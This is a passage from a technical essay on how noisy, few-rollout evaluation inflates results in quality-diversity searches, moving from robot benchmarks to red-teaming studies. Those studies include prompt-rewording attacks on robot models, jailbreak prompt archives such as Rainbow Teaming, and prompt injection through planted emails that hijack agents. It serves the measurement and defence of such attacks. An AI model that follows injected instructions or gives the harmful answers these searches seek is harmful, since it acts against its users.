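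Suppose all the candidates for one cell are equally good and each run adds normally distributed noise. After 1,000 candidates, the winner's curse will make the stored score about 3.2 standard deviations too high. A new candidate whose true score is one standard deviation better then has only a 1–2% chance of replacing the elite.

Noise in the features causes a different error. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor reports three. The algorithm files the robot under three-legged walking, where no three-legged walker is fast enough to replace it. The archive then has no real three-legged walker, even if the robot's recorded speed is accurate. A red team would have the same problem if a language model labelled a blunt threat as a polite request, because the threat could then keep every polite email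 out of the cell for polite requests.

### Corrected archives

To find out how much of an archive is due to luck, researchers build a *corrected archive*. They re-run every elite many times, combine the results into one estimate of its score and features, and use that estimate to place the elite in an empty archive under the usual rules. Some elites move to a different cell, and if two land in the same cell, only the better one stays, so the corrected archive often has more empty cells than the original. The re-runs don't count towards the search's budget because the search never uses their results.

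Early studies re-ran each elite 50 or 100 times. To check how many re-runs are enough, Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared smaller samples with the result of 16,384 runs, which they treated as the truth. The error had levelled off by 512 runs, so they used the median of 512 runs. The mean was about equally accurate.

In *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022) tested MAP-Elites on a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach many different positions. When they corrected the archive by re-running each elite 50 times, it lost up to 80% of its filled cells and up to 80% of its total score (the sum of all the elites' scores). Random search had filled far fewer cells, but its solutions were more reproducible.

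### Adaptive sampling

The obvious remedy is to run every new solution several times and use its average. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, proposed spending the runs more selectively. Under their method, a new solution gets one run, which assigns it to a cell. If the cell is empty, the solution moves in. If the cell has an elite, the algorithm compares their averages:

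- If the newcomer is behind, the algorithm runs the elite once more and rejects the newcomer if it is still behind.
- If the newcomer is level or ahead, it gets another run, and this continues until it has had as many runs as the elite. If it is still ahead, it takes over the cell.

Elites that survive many challenges therefore collect many runs, while most weak newcomers get only one or two. If the extra runs show that an elite belongs in another cell, the algorithm moves it there and promotes the runner-up. It stores ten solutions per cell to make this possible. When features are noisy, it rejects a newcomer only after more than half of the newcomer's runs have landed in the cell.

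Justesen and colleagues compared this method with averages over 1, 10 or 100 runs on three problems. Two use the Rastrigin function, a standard optimisation test with many misleading local optima. One of these adds noise to the score, with a standard deviation of 25 on a scale of about 250, and the other adds noise to both the score and the features. The third problem is BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot in an environment that is already random.

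When only the score was noisy, adaptive sampling gave the highest corrected total. When the features were noisy too, the corrected archives from fixed averaging got worse as the search continued, because unstable solutions gradually took over the cells. The search's own records can't show this decline, because stored scores can only increase. Averaging over 100 runs looked best on this problem if the search could stop early, but finding the right moment to stop would take many re-runs.

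On BipedalWalker, averaging over ten runs did best and adaptive sampling came second. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the researchers ran the walker experiment only once and each Rastrigin experiment three times. It does show that adaptive sampling doesn't always beat a well-chosen fixed number of runs.

### Five ways to spend the same budget

Adaptive sampling is slow on modern hardware because each run depends on the result of the last, while current simulators can process thousands of runs at once. Flageat and Cully's 2023 comparison therefore used methods that work in parallel, including an approximation of adaptive sampling. It gave every method the same number of runs per generation, which they call the sampling size. Their main methods differ in how they divide those runs:

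| Method | Runs of each new solution | Treatment of stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | Keeps them until a higher score appears |
| Fixed sampling | 32 | Keeps them until a higher average appears |
| Deep-Grid | 1 | Replaces them at random |
| Archive re-sampling | 1 | Re-runs all of them every generation |
| Parallel adaptive sampling | As many as the median stored solution has had | Re-runs all of them every generation |

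*Deep-Grid* drops the rule that only a better solution can replace an elite. It stores up to 32 solutions in each cell and adds every new one, replacing a random solution if the cell is full. To create a new solution, it picks a random cell, then selects a solution from it with probability proportional to score. A solution that scored well by luck will soon disappear, and its altered copies will probably score worse or land in other cells. A reliably good solution tends to refill its cell with similar copies. The group of similar solutions in a cell therefore substitutes for running each solution repeatedly.

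*Archive re-sampling* keeps a running average for each stored solution. At the start of each generation, it empties the archive, runs every solution once more, and puts each one back according to its updated average. A solution that was stored because of a lucky run soon loses its place. However, a new solution with one lucky run can still replace one that has been run many times, so parallel adaptive sampling also gives new solutions more runs as the search goes on.

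The comparison used four simulated robots:

- **Arm:** a jointed arm that has to reach different points.
- **Hexapod:** a six-legged robot that has to reach different positions.
- **Walker:** a two-legged robot that has to move forward quickly with different gaits.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot that has to reach different positions without using much energy.

Arm and Hexapod have artificial noise on their scores and features. Walker and Ant instead start each run with slightly different joint positions and speeds, so some controllers are more consistent than others. Flageat and Cully ran each method ten times on each robot at sampling sizes of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384.

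Standard MAP-Elites consistently overstated its own archive the most. On Walker, its corrected archive was even worse than that of a baseline that generated random solutions and never built on its elites. Flageat and Cully attribute the overstatement to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing slightly altered copies of the same solution until one scores well by chance. Random solutions are less closely related, so a mediocre solution gets fewer such chances.

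Deep-Grid gave the best combination of corrected score and speed on Arm, Hexapod and Walker but did poorly on Ant. Archive re-sampling and parallel adaptive sampling were clearly the best on Ant when the sampling size was large enough to use them. With 1,024 cells and two solutions per cell, re-running the whole archive takes up to 2,048 runs per generation, more than the smaller sampling sizes allow.

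An earlier experiment shows why re-runs should check features as well as scores. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, found that fewer than 20% of the elites in standard MAP-Elites archives were in the right cell. A version of adaptive sampling that couldn't move misfiled elites did even worse. If a strong solution is in the wrong cell, more runs only confirm that it is strong, which makes it harder to replace. Only about 20% of Deep-Grid's cells were misjudged, but that figure is based on the average behaviour of the solutions in each cell rather than on one chosen elite.

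These results may not carry over directly to a new problem. Flageat and Cully used 1,520 extra runs of the whole search, on the same four robots, to choose the settings for their 2023 comparison. They had also designed Deep-Grid and the re-sampling methods themselves.

### Why repeating every candidate can hurt

In the 2023 comparison, fixed sampling, which ran each solution 32 times rather than once, produced less diverse archives than the other methods. At a sampling size of 256, it did worse than standard MAP-Elites, and on Hexapod and Ant the two were about equal.

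With 256 runs per generation, MAP-Elites can try 256 new solutions, while fixed sampling can try only eight because it runs each one 32 times. Flageat and Cully also argue that fixed sampling rejects solutions that could have led to better ones. An early controller that walks well only occasionally may have a poor average over 32 runs and never enter the archive, even if a small change would have made it reliable. They conclude that letting uncertain solutions in and testing them later is better. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from rejecting unreliable solutions and how much from trying fewer.

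How much repetition hurts the search also depends on the budget. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) compared standard MAP-Elites with fixed sampling, using as many as 430 million runs for each. With that many runs, fixed sampling had the higher corrected total on all three robots, including 307 against 118 on Ant. Repeating every run is reasonable when runs are plentiful, but a red team limited to a few thousand rollouts is much closer to the situation in which repetition leaves too few runs for the search.

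Fixed sampling remains common. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), for example, a MAP-Elites search runs each of its 1,000 candidates for 50 episodes (50,000 in total) before storing or rejecting it.

### Repairing an archive or re-testing part of it

Grillotti and colleagues propose ARIA, which repairs an archive after the search has finished. It runs each solution many times to find the cell where the solution lands on average, then adjusts the solution to land there more reliably. For each adjustment, ARIA tests thousands of slightly altered copies and ranks them. Copies that land in the target cell come first, ordered from highest score to lowest, followed by those that miss, ordered from closest to the cell's centre to farthest. ARIA then moves the solution's parameters towards those of the higher-ranked copies. After repairing the existing solutions, it uses the same procedure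 to fill neighbouring empty cells.

ARIA increased the number of filled cells in the corrected archives by at least 50% on all three robots. On Ant, its corrected total was 766, compared with 307 for fixed sampling and 118 for MAP-Elites. The results also depended on the starting point. On Walker, ARIA's total was 248 when it started from one well-optimised controller, but 81 when it started from a MAP-Elites archive, less than half the total for fixed sampling.

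ARIA's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. The MAP-Elites archives it started from took 2 million runs to create, and ARIA used up to 430 million. It also needs solutions made of numbers that it can change gradually, such as joint angles or neural network weights, and the words of an email don't have an obvious equivalent.

Extract-MAP-Elites, which Flageat, Huber and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs far fewer runs. It reserves a quarter of each generation's runs for re-testing stored solutions and uses the rest to try new ones. It stores eight solutions in each cell, and higher-ranked solutions are more likely to be re-tested. The algorithm removes each chosen solution from the archive, runs it again, and combines the new result with the old ones. The solution then competes for a place in the archive as a new solution would.

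At 1,024 runs per generation, this method matched or beat the best competing method on every benchmark problem, and it beat all the competing methods on Ant. Archive re-sampling also did well where it could run, but re-testing the whole archive would have exceeded the budget on Hexapod and Ant. The original adaptive sampling method did well on Arm but used too many runs for re-testing on the more complex robots.

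Flageat and colleagues also added partial re-testing to PGA-MAP-Elites, a version of the algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to improve solutions. In each generation, the original method tested 128 new solutions, while the modified one tested 96 and re-tested 32 old ones. With the same total number of runs, the modified method had a higher corrected total on all three robots tested. This is the most useful result here for a tester with a fixed number of runs, because it shows that moving a quarter of them from exploration to re-testing can improve the overall result.

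In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), the solutions are versions of the software around a language model. Testing each version on a random part of the task set kept the search's results close to those of full testing. Deciding which versions to keep was harder, because an average over easy tasks isn't comparable with one over hard tasks. Simple averages ranked the versions about as well overall as scores that used a statistical model to estimate results on the untested tasks, but they chose a substantially worse top ten. A red team that tests different emails during different user tasks needs a similar adjustment for task difficulty before replacing one email with another.

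### From continuous scores to yes-or-no outcomes

The same problem arises in red-teaming, because an archive that keeps the highest score without rechecking it will collect lucky results, whatever the score measures. But the robots' scores vary continuously, while an attack on an agent usually either succeeds or fails.

With continuous scores, an even luckier result can always come along and replace the elite. With failure rates, the first email to fail in every rollout keeps its cell for good. Suppose that 5% of the emails the search tries in one cell have a failure probability of p = 0.5, that the rest have p = 0.1, and that each email is an independent draw. The number of rollouts per email then decides how often the permanent elite is a dangerous one:

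| Rollouts per email | Chance that the permanent elite has p = 0.5 | Average number of emails tried first | Average rollouts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 57% | 45 | 91 |
| 4 | 97% | 311 | 1,242 |

With one rollout per email, the cell fills almost immediately, usually with the wrong email. Four rollouts per email nearly always find the right one, but one cell then takes more than 1,200 rollouts. Dropping each email after its first clean rollout leads to the same permanent elite in about 357 rollouts, because an email with a clean rollout can no longer have a perfect record. Letting new emails replace old ones when they tie would keep the cell changing, but it wouldn't make the current elite any more likely to be dangerous.

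Adaptive sampling needs more caution with yes-or-no results. Suppose the algorithm compares a new email with p = 0.8 to an elite with failures in five of ten rollouts. If the new email's first rollout is clean, its average is zero and the algorithm rejects it. Including later rejections, the algorithm rejects the better email about a quarter of the time. Requiring several rollouts before any rejection would reduce these mistakes but use more rollouts on harmless emails.

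Deep-Grid has a different weakness. It selects solutions within a cell in proportion to their scores, but after one rollout each email scores either zero or one. An email with p = 0.1 that happened to work therefore scores the same as a successful one with p = 0.9. Deep-Grid relies on similar copies to separate the two over time, which works only if small changes to an email usually have small effects on p. That assumption is plausible for a robot's joint angles but less certain for the wording of an instruction.

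When correcting an archive of yes-or-no results, the tester should also replace the median with the mean. The median of 512 such results is almost always zero or one, so an email with p = 0.3 would appear harmless. The mean has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points after 512 rollouts. Correcting 256 cells this way takes about 131,000 rollouts, which is routine for a fast simulator but too many for most tests of language-model agents. A red team will usually need to use fewer re-runs or check a random sample of cells.

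The closest experiments with yes-or-no outcomes concern language models that improve their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a model writes four new versions of its instruction in each generation. The search scores each version by how many questions the model answers correctly with it, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. This amounts to an archive with a single cell. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the search never used.

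In the main experiment, with eight runs per setting, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the search used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions, because the search used the same ones throughout. An agent that behaves randomly would add another source of error, which would usually make the winner's curse worse, according to Hu and Tang's model.

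The experiments also tested stricter rules for replacing the current instruction, but none improved the final result overall. One rule chose the best version on half of the questions and adopted it only if it beat the current version on the other half. With 16 questions, that rule ended 1.6 points below the keep-the-best rule on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement in the two settings where the most improvement was possible. As with fixed sampling in the robot experiments, demanding stronger evidence at every step can limit the search's progress.

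One possible reason is that a current version with a lucky score is harder to beat, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. In their runs, scores overstated the gains from later replacements less than a model of fresh tests predicted, which is consistent with lock-in. But they couldn't isolate the cause, and in a small trial, drawing new questions for every generation didn't improve the final result.

Checking the result afterwards worked better. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one reached after 19 generations on 64 unused questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used to test new versions. The check removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as many of the real gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred unused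 questions.

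## Red-teaming studies that search with archives

The simulated robots in the previous section took so little compute that researchers could re-run them hundreds of times and measure how much of an archive was due to luck. Red teams that attack language models or large robot controllers rarely check their archives so thoroughly. They typically run each input between one and ten times during the search, and only some of them re-run the winning inputs afterward.

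### Four rollouts per environment

Zhao and colleagues' search for difficult robot scenes shows most clearly how using only a few rollouts affects a search. Their method, Q-DEG, targets vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and changes the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the surfaces. If a change would make the instruction wrong, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, Q-DEG moves the objects back just far enough to make the instruction correct again.

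In each iteration, an optimiser proposes eight environments and the robot attempts its task four times in each. An environment's score is the share of attempts that fail, except that four failures out of four count as zero, so the possible scores are 0, 25%, 50% and 75%. Q-DEG then compresses the model's internal activations at the start of the task to two numbers and uses them to place the environment in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A cell can hold several environments.

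Zhao and colleagues point out that an estimate from so few rollouts takes only a few distinct values. If the search rewarded an environment only for beating the best score in its cell, most candidates would tie or lose, and the optimiser would learn little from them. Q-DEG therefore gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at zero. An environment with score s earns s − t, and the threshold then becomes

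0.9t + 0.1 · max(s, t).

One environment with a score of 75% raises a new cell's threshold to 7.5%, and ten in a row raise it to 49%. Under an elitist rule, no later environment could have entered the cell after the first, because no score can exceed 75%. The slow threshold avoids that, but it never falls, even if later evidence shows that the cell's environments are easy. It also doesn't make the scores more accurate.

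Resetting the score to zero when all four runs fail changes which environments score highest in the search. An environment with failure probability p has an average score of p − p⁴, because all four runs fail with probability p⁴ and the reset then lowers the score from 1 to 0.

| Failure probability | Chance of 1 to 3 failures in 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 10% |
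| 0.25 | 68% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 82% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 24% |

On average, the search rates an environment with p = 0.9 no higher than one with p = 0.25, because it discards the p = 0.9 environment about 66% of the time. Running an environment four more times before discarding it would lower that rate to 43%, but many of the extra rollouts would go to environments that the robot can't handle at all.

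The loss matters less for collecting training data, which was Zhao and colleagues' aim. They fine-tune the robot on its shortest successful rollout from each environment where it both succeeded and failed. An easy environment included by chance adds an unnecessary training example, which does little harm. The paper also uses the same rule to count a robot's weaknesses, for which it is much less suitable.

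### How many of the environments are hard

Zhao and colleagues call an environment "feasibly adversarial" if the robot fails at least once and succeeds at least once in its four rollouts, and they compare search methods by how many such environments each one finds. Each method gets 3,200 rollouts, enough to test 800 environments. They don't say whether this budget is for each task or for all ten together, but they report a single count after 3,200 rollouts, which suggests that it covers all ten.

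Some of those environments will count as feasibly adversarial by chance. The strongest of the three models, π0.5, fails in 1.6% of rollouts on the unmodified tasks (eight of 500). If the search changed nothing that affected the robot's performance, each environment would still have a 6% chance of a mixed result, and about 50 of the 800 would qualify. With so few failures to estimate from, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 95. For OpenVLA-OFT, which fails 3.8% of the time on the same tasks, the expected number would be about 115.

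The count also misleads when a model is very weak. One baseline, which drew the scene's parameters uniformly from their whole range, found no feasibly adversarial environments for π0-FAST, the weakest model, because the model failed so consistently. A developer who read the count as a measure of risk would conclude that the robot had no weaknesses in those scenes.

Fresh rollouts give a better estimate of the success rate. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's feasibly adversarial environments and ran the original model four more times in each. During the search, the model's success rate in each of these environments had been 25%, 50% or 75%. But in the environments that the randomisation baseline found for π0.5 by making small random changes to the default scene, the success rate averaged 77.38% in the new rollouts, which is above the 75% maximum for selection.

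This is what we would expect from the winner's curse, though Zhao and colleagues don't comment on it. Suppose every environment had a failure probability of 22.6%, which matches the new average. Those with mixed results would then have shown an average success rate of about 65% during the search, 12 points below their true rate. The published percentages fit a set of only 42 environments, so the new success rate could exceed 75% by chance. But the average during the search would have reached 75% only if every environment had failed exactly once.

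The new average failure rate of 23% is still about 14 times the rate on the unmodified tasks, so it doesn't mean that the set is mostly noise. But the average doesn't show whether the difficulty is spread evenly. It would be the same if 70% of the environments were as easy as the unmodified tasks and the robot succeeded only 28% of the time in the rest. The individual results would help to settle this, because about 36% of environments should have four new successes if all are equally hard, compared with about 66% in the uneven case.

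Q-DEG's own environments remained hard in new rollouts. The original π0.5 succeeded in only 38.03% of these rollouts, and after fine-tuning it succeeded in 81.81%. Because both figures come from new rollouts, lucky selection can't explain the improvement. For environments this hard, the selection rule probably understates the failure rate, because an environment with four failures can't enter the set. The improvement may not extend to very different scenes, since the training and test environments came from the same search.

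### Instructions that fail about half the time

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DIG, a method that keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. A language model rewords a command such as "push the Coke can" in eight styles, including slang, needless adverbs and step-by-step detail. The archive keeps one instruction per style, and a new instruction replaces the old one only if it has a higher *failure variance*, p(1 − p), where p is the robot's failure rate. This measure peaks when the robot fails half the time. Srikanth and colleagues chose it because instructions that fail every time are often unrealistic.

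They write that each instruction gets multiple rollouts. The scores in an example archive, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 and 1.00, which match two, three, four and five failures in ten rollouts. An instruction that produces five failures in ten rollouts gets the maximum score, and no later instruction can replace it.

This is less of a problem than in an archive that keeps the highest failure rate, because failure variance changes slowly near its peak. An instruction with p = 0.3 that happens to fail five times out of ten gets a score of 1.00, though its true score is 0.84. The error is larger for easier instructions. With p = 0.2, the true score is 0.64, but there is a 12% chance of four to six failures, which give a score of at least 0.96. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, Q-DIG usually tries 60 instructions over eight styles, or seven or eight per style. If every instruction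 in a style had p = 0.2, the cell would still score 0.96 or more about 60% of the time.

Srikanth and colleagues re-tested much more than most. They ran each instruction 50 times, including two per task kept out of the training data. On those, the three original models succeeded 63.9%, 67.5% and 33.7% of the time, compared with 97.4%, 96.8% and 77.0% on the original wording. So the rewording does make the robots fail more often. The paper doesn't compare these results with the same instructions' scores from the search, which would show how much the scores had changed.

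Q-DIG filled 97% of its cells on LIBERO-Goal and 91% on another set of tasks. A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a dangerous instruction, because an empty cell accepts the first instruction that fits it. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, lists a step-by-step instruction for pushing a can, and the task succeeded in all ten simulated trials and again on a real robot.

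The other real-robot results also rest on ten trials each. The instruction to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" worked in four of ten trials in simulation and in none of ten on the real robot, a difference with a p-value of 0.09 under Fisher's exact test. Srikanth and colleagues see similar trends in the two settings, but ten trials in each are too few to show whether the simulator is accurate. The evidence that fine-tuning helped with this instruction is much stronger, because the robot went from no successes in ten trials to seven (p = 0.003).

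### One response per prompt

Searches for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers usually take only one response per prompt. This design goes back to *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which brought MAP-Elites to language-model red-teaming. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles. In each iteration, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell, and the target model answers it once. A judge compares this answer with the one stored for that cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

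The judge votes several times, with the two answers in different orders, and the majority decides. This reduces the judge's own randomness and its bias towards whichever answer comes first. It doesn't reduce randomness in the target, because every vote concerns the same two answers. Suppose 20 prompts compete for a cell, and each has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. There is an 88% chance that at least one will do so, and a reliable judge will then keep that prompt, even though its next answer still has only a 10% chance of being harmful.

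Samvelyan and colleagues compared answers instead of scoring them because a score with a fixed maximum eventually reaches it, and the search can then no longer identify a better prompt. Comparison avoids that problem but favours the prompt with the luckiest single answer.

Their re-tests show that luck can't account for most of the archive. They put the final prompts to the same models again, took four new responses to each, and counted a prompt as successful if any response was harmful. Between 90% and 96% of prompts succeeded, depending on the model, with 95% for Llama 2-chat 7B. If the responses were independent, the average chance of a harmful response to a single attempt on that model was at least 53%, far above 10%. The average would be 53% if all prompts were equally effective, and could be as high as 95% if each prompt either always worked or never did.

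Samvelyan and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of four answers is harmful, on the reasonable grounds that an attacker can ask again. But this gives the judge four chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful. The results also depended heavily on the judge. In a test with 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours, one judge counted 8 successful prompts and another counted 66. In a separate experiment on cyberattacks, the automatic judge marked every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

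A model's results on a fixed list of prompts are also a poor guide to what a new search will find. After fine-tuning on prompts from 12 archives, Llama 2-chat 7B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts from three other archives. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts drew harmful answers.

### Keeping many prompts, or only the best

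*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A small judge model estimates the probability that the target's answer is unsafe, and the archive keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. A weak prompt therefore can't block a better one. However, the archive has no rule for removing prompts, so one that got in through an unusual answer stays permanently. On one target model, the searches collected an average of about 10,400 prompts.

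Dang and colleagues also report what happens if they pick one prompt per cell, using either the median score or the highest. A larger judge then decides which attacks succeeded. These are the attack success rates, as shares of prompts, for searches that started from the same dataset of harmful questions:

| Target model | Rainbow Teaming | All prompts | Median per cell | Highest per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
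| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 71% | 73% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 83% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 79% | 77% | 91% |
| Ministral 8B | 54% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

For Llama 3.1, choosing the highest score instead of the median adds 16 points without changing the search. Some of that gain is real, because better prompts tend to score higher, but some may be luck, depending on which answers the larger judge read. If it read the answers that had earned the high scores, it could correct the small judge's mistakes but not remove the luck of an unusually harmful answer from the target. Having the target answer the prompts again would remove that luck too.

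The abstract compares the highest-score version with Rainbow Teaming (95.55% against 54.36% on Ministral). The median is fairer, because the highest score is the best of about 100 prompts per cell. With the median, the improvement over Rainbow Teaming is still large, so the winner's curse explains at most a small part of the improvement.

The comparison with nine other attack methods uses a different denominator. RainbowPlus makes up to ten prompts from each of 400 harmful requests, and a request counts as a success if any of its prompts works. Its success rate averaged 81.1%, against 77.2% for the strongest competitor. Ten independent attempts that each worked 15% of the time would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, so the average is weak evidence of how reliable any one prompt is.

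### Checking the labels but not the answers

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train several attacker models, each specialising in certain attack styles. Their archive has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, and they measure success by adding up the highest toxicity score in each cell. As they describe the algorithm, the target answers each new prompt once, and the score is based on that answer.

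A score that is high by chance raises the total and can also skew the attackers' training, because about half of the training steps reuse stored prompts with their old scores. The search picks high-scoring prompts more often, so a prompt that worked once by chance may serve as a good example many times without being tested on the target again.

As a partial check on the archive, Wang and colleagues later had a new judge relabel every prompt's style, moved the prompts to the matching cells, and added up the scores again. The total fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method still beat the alternatives on all three target models.

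This is half of the corrected-archive check, in which robotics researchers re-run every elite and place it in the archive again. It corrects the categories but keeps the original toxicity scores, so it can't show how often the prompts would work a second time. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the totals, because the trained attackers all had the same number of evaluations and so similar chances of getting lucky.

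### Removing the randomness

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) avoided noisy scores by fixing the random seed, the number that determines every random event in a simulation. Each input always gives the same result, so one run per input is enough. They searched for situations in which trained controllers crash a lunar lander, make a two-legged robot fall, or drive a taxi into a wall. With 5,000 tests per search, MAP-Elites found about 30% more failures than random testing for the walking robot, up to 206% more for the lander, and up to 12% more for the taxi.

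Fixing the seed makes failures reproducible, which helps engineers find the cause, but it doesn't measure p. An input with p = 0.3 has a 30% chance of failing under the seed the tester picks, and rerunning it with that seed always gives the same result. If it fails, it looks as serious as an input with p = 1, and if it passes, the search misses it. Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge that they can find only a subset of the detectable faults this way, and leave random behaviour to future work.

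A red team that attacks a commercial language model usually can't use this method, because the model's answers can vary even at temperature 0.

### The price of running the winners again

| Search | Runs per input during the search | What the search keeps | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | Environments with 1 to 3 failures, as training data | 4 new rollouts in a fifth of them |
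| Srikanth and colleagues | Apparently 10 | The instruction closest to 50% failures in each style | 50 new rollouts per instruction |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 1 | The prompt with the more harmful answer | 4 new answers, of which any harmful one counts |
| Dang and colleagues | 1 | Every prompt that scores above 0.6 | A larger judge |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | The highest toxicity score in each cell | New style labels, old scores |
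| Mazouni and colleagues | 1, with a fixed seed | The run with the lowest reward in each cell (MAP-Elites version) | None |

Limited computation is a good reason to use few rollouts during a search. Srikanth and colleagues could run only 3 to 12 iterations because their robot simulations take so much computation. It is a weaker reason not to re-run the winners, since there are usually far fewer winners than candidates. Running each of Q-DIG's eight stored instructions 20 more times would take 160 rollouts per task, while the search itself would take about 600 if each instruction got ten. But generating 20 new answers to each of Rainbow Teaming's 100 prompts would take 2,000 answers, about as many as the search used.

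RainbowPlus keeps too many prompts to re-run them all, but a red team that only needs the archive's average success rate can measure it to within about five percentage points by collecting one new answer to each of 200 randomly chosen prompts.

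## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Most of the searches in the previous section ran each attack only a few times. Other researchers have run the same agent on the same input 10, 25 or 50 times, which shows directly how much its behaviour varies.

### Ten runs of 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind on ordinary software work rather than attacks. They gave agents the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which ask them to resolve reported issues in real software projects. Unit tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 attempts in all.

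Most published scores for such agents come from a single run. In this experiment, the gap between the best and worst runs of the same model and scaffold was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average with the simpler scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A range tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is a steadier measure. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, so a two-point improvement between single runs could easily be noise.

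At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's scores with the same scaffold still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and its average fell by 11 points. A red team that tests at temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore get results that still vary and also misrepresent the agent people use. Commercial models can vary at this setting too. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two of them 20 harmless questions, ten times each, and the exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

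A score over 500 tasks hides most of the variation on individual tasks, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks would have mixed results. These figures imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a higher median, 0.74, for single-turn coding problems, so repeated runs are more informative for an agent like this one than for those problems.

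### How small differences spread

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference was at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run.

In one example, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about how to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory and so got different text back. The first eventually inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second found the right place and passed the tests.

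This shows how a small difference can spread, but not that the wording decided the outcome. The two runs had many later chances to diverge, and nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, even those that reach the same result. To measure the effect of the first difference, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

For a red team, the early part of a run also determines whether the agent encounters the attack. If the attack is a planted email, the agent's failure probability p is the chance that it opens the email multiplied by the chance that it obeys after reading it. If both are one half, p is 0.25. A tester who records whether the agent opened the email can estimate both chances from the same rollouts, which is useful because reducing each one requires a different fix.

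The coding experiment can't show how often any attack works. Nobody was trying to make these agents fail, and an agent that solves a task only half the time might still ignore a planted instruction every time. But red-teaming also requires measuring ordinary variation before claiming an effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, which tested ways to make coding agents cheaper. They ran each unmodified agent three times on each benchmark and used the spread as a noise floor. This floor is rough, because with three runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. They also repeated nine of the modified setups, and in eight the noise was not distinguishably larger than in the unmodified agents.

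### Twenty-five attempts at each hijacking

In January 2025, CAISI published a test of agent hijacking that repeated each attack. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is still useful. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework that combines an ordinary user request with a malicious task hidden in the data the agent reads. Across five malicious tasks of very different severity, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts each.

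The surprising part is that it wasn't higher. If every attack had p = 0.57 and attempts were independent, the chance of 25 clean rollouts in a row would be

0.43^25 ≈ 0.0000000007,

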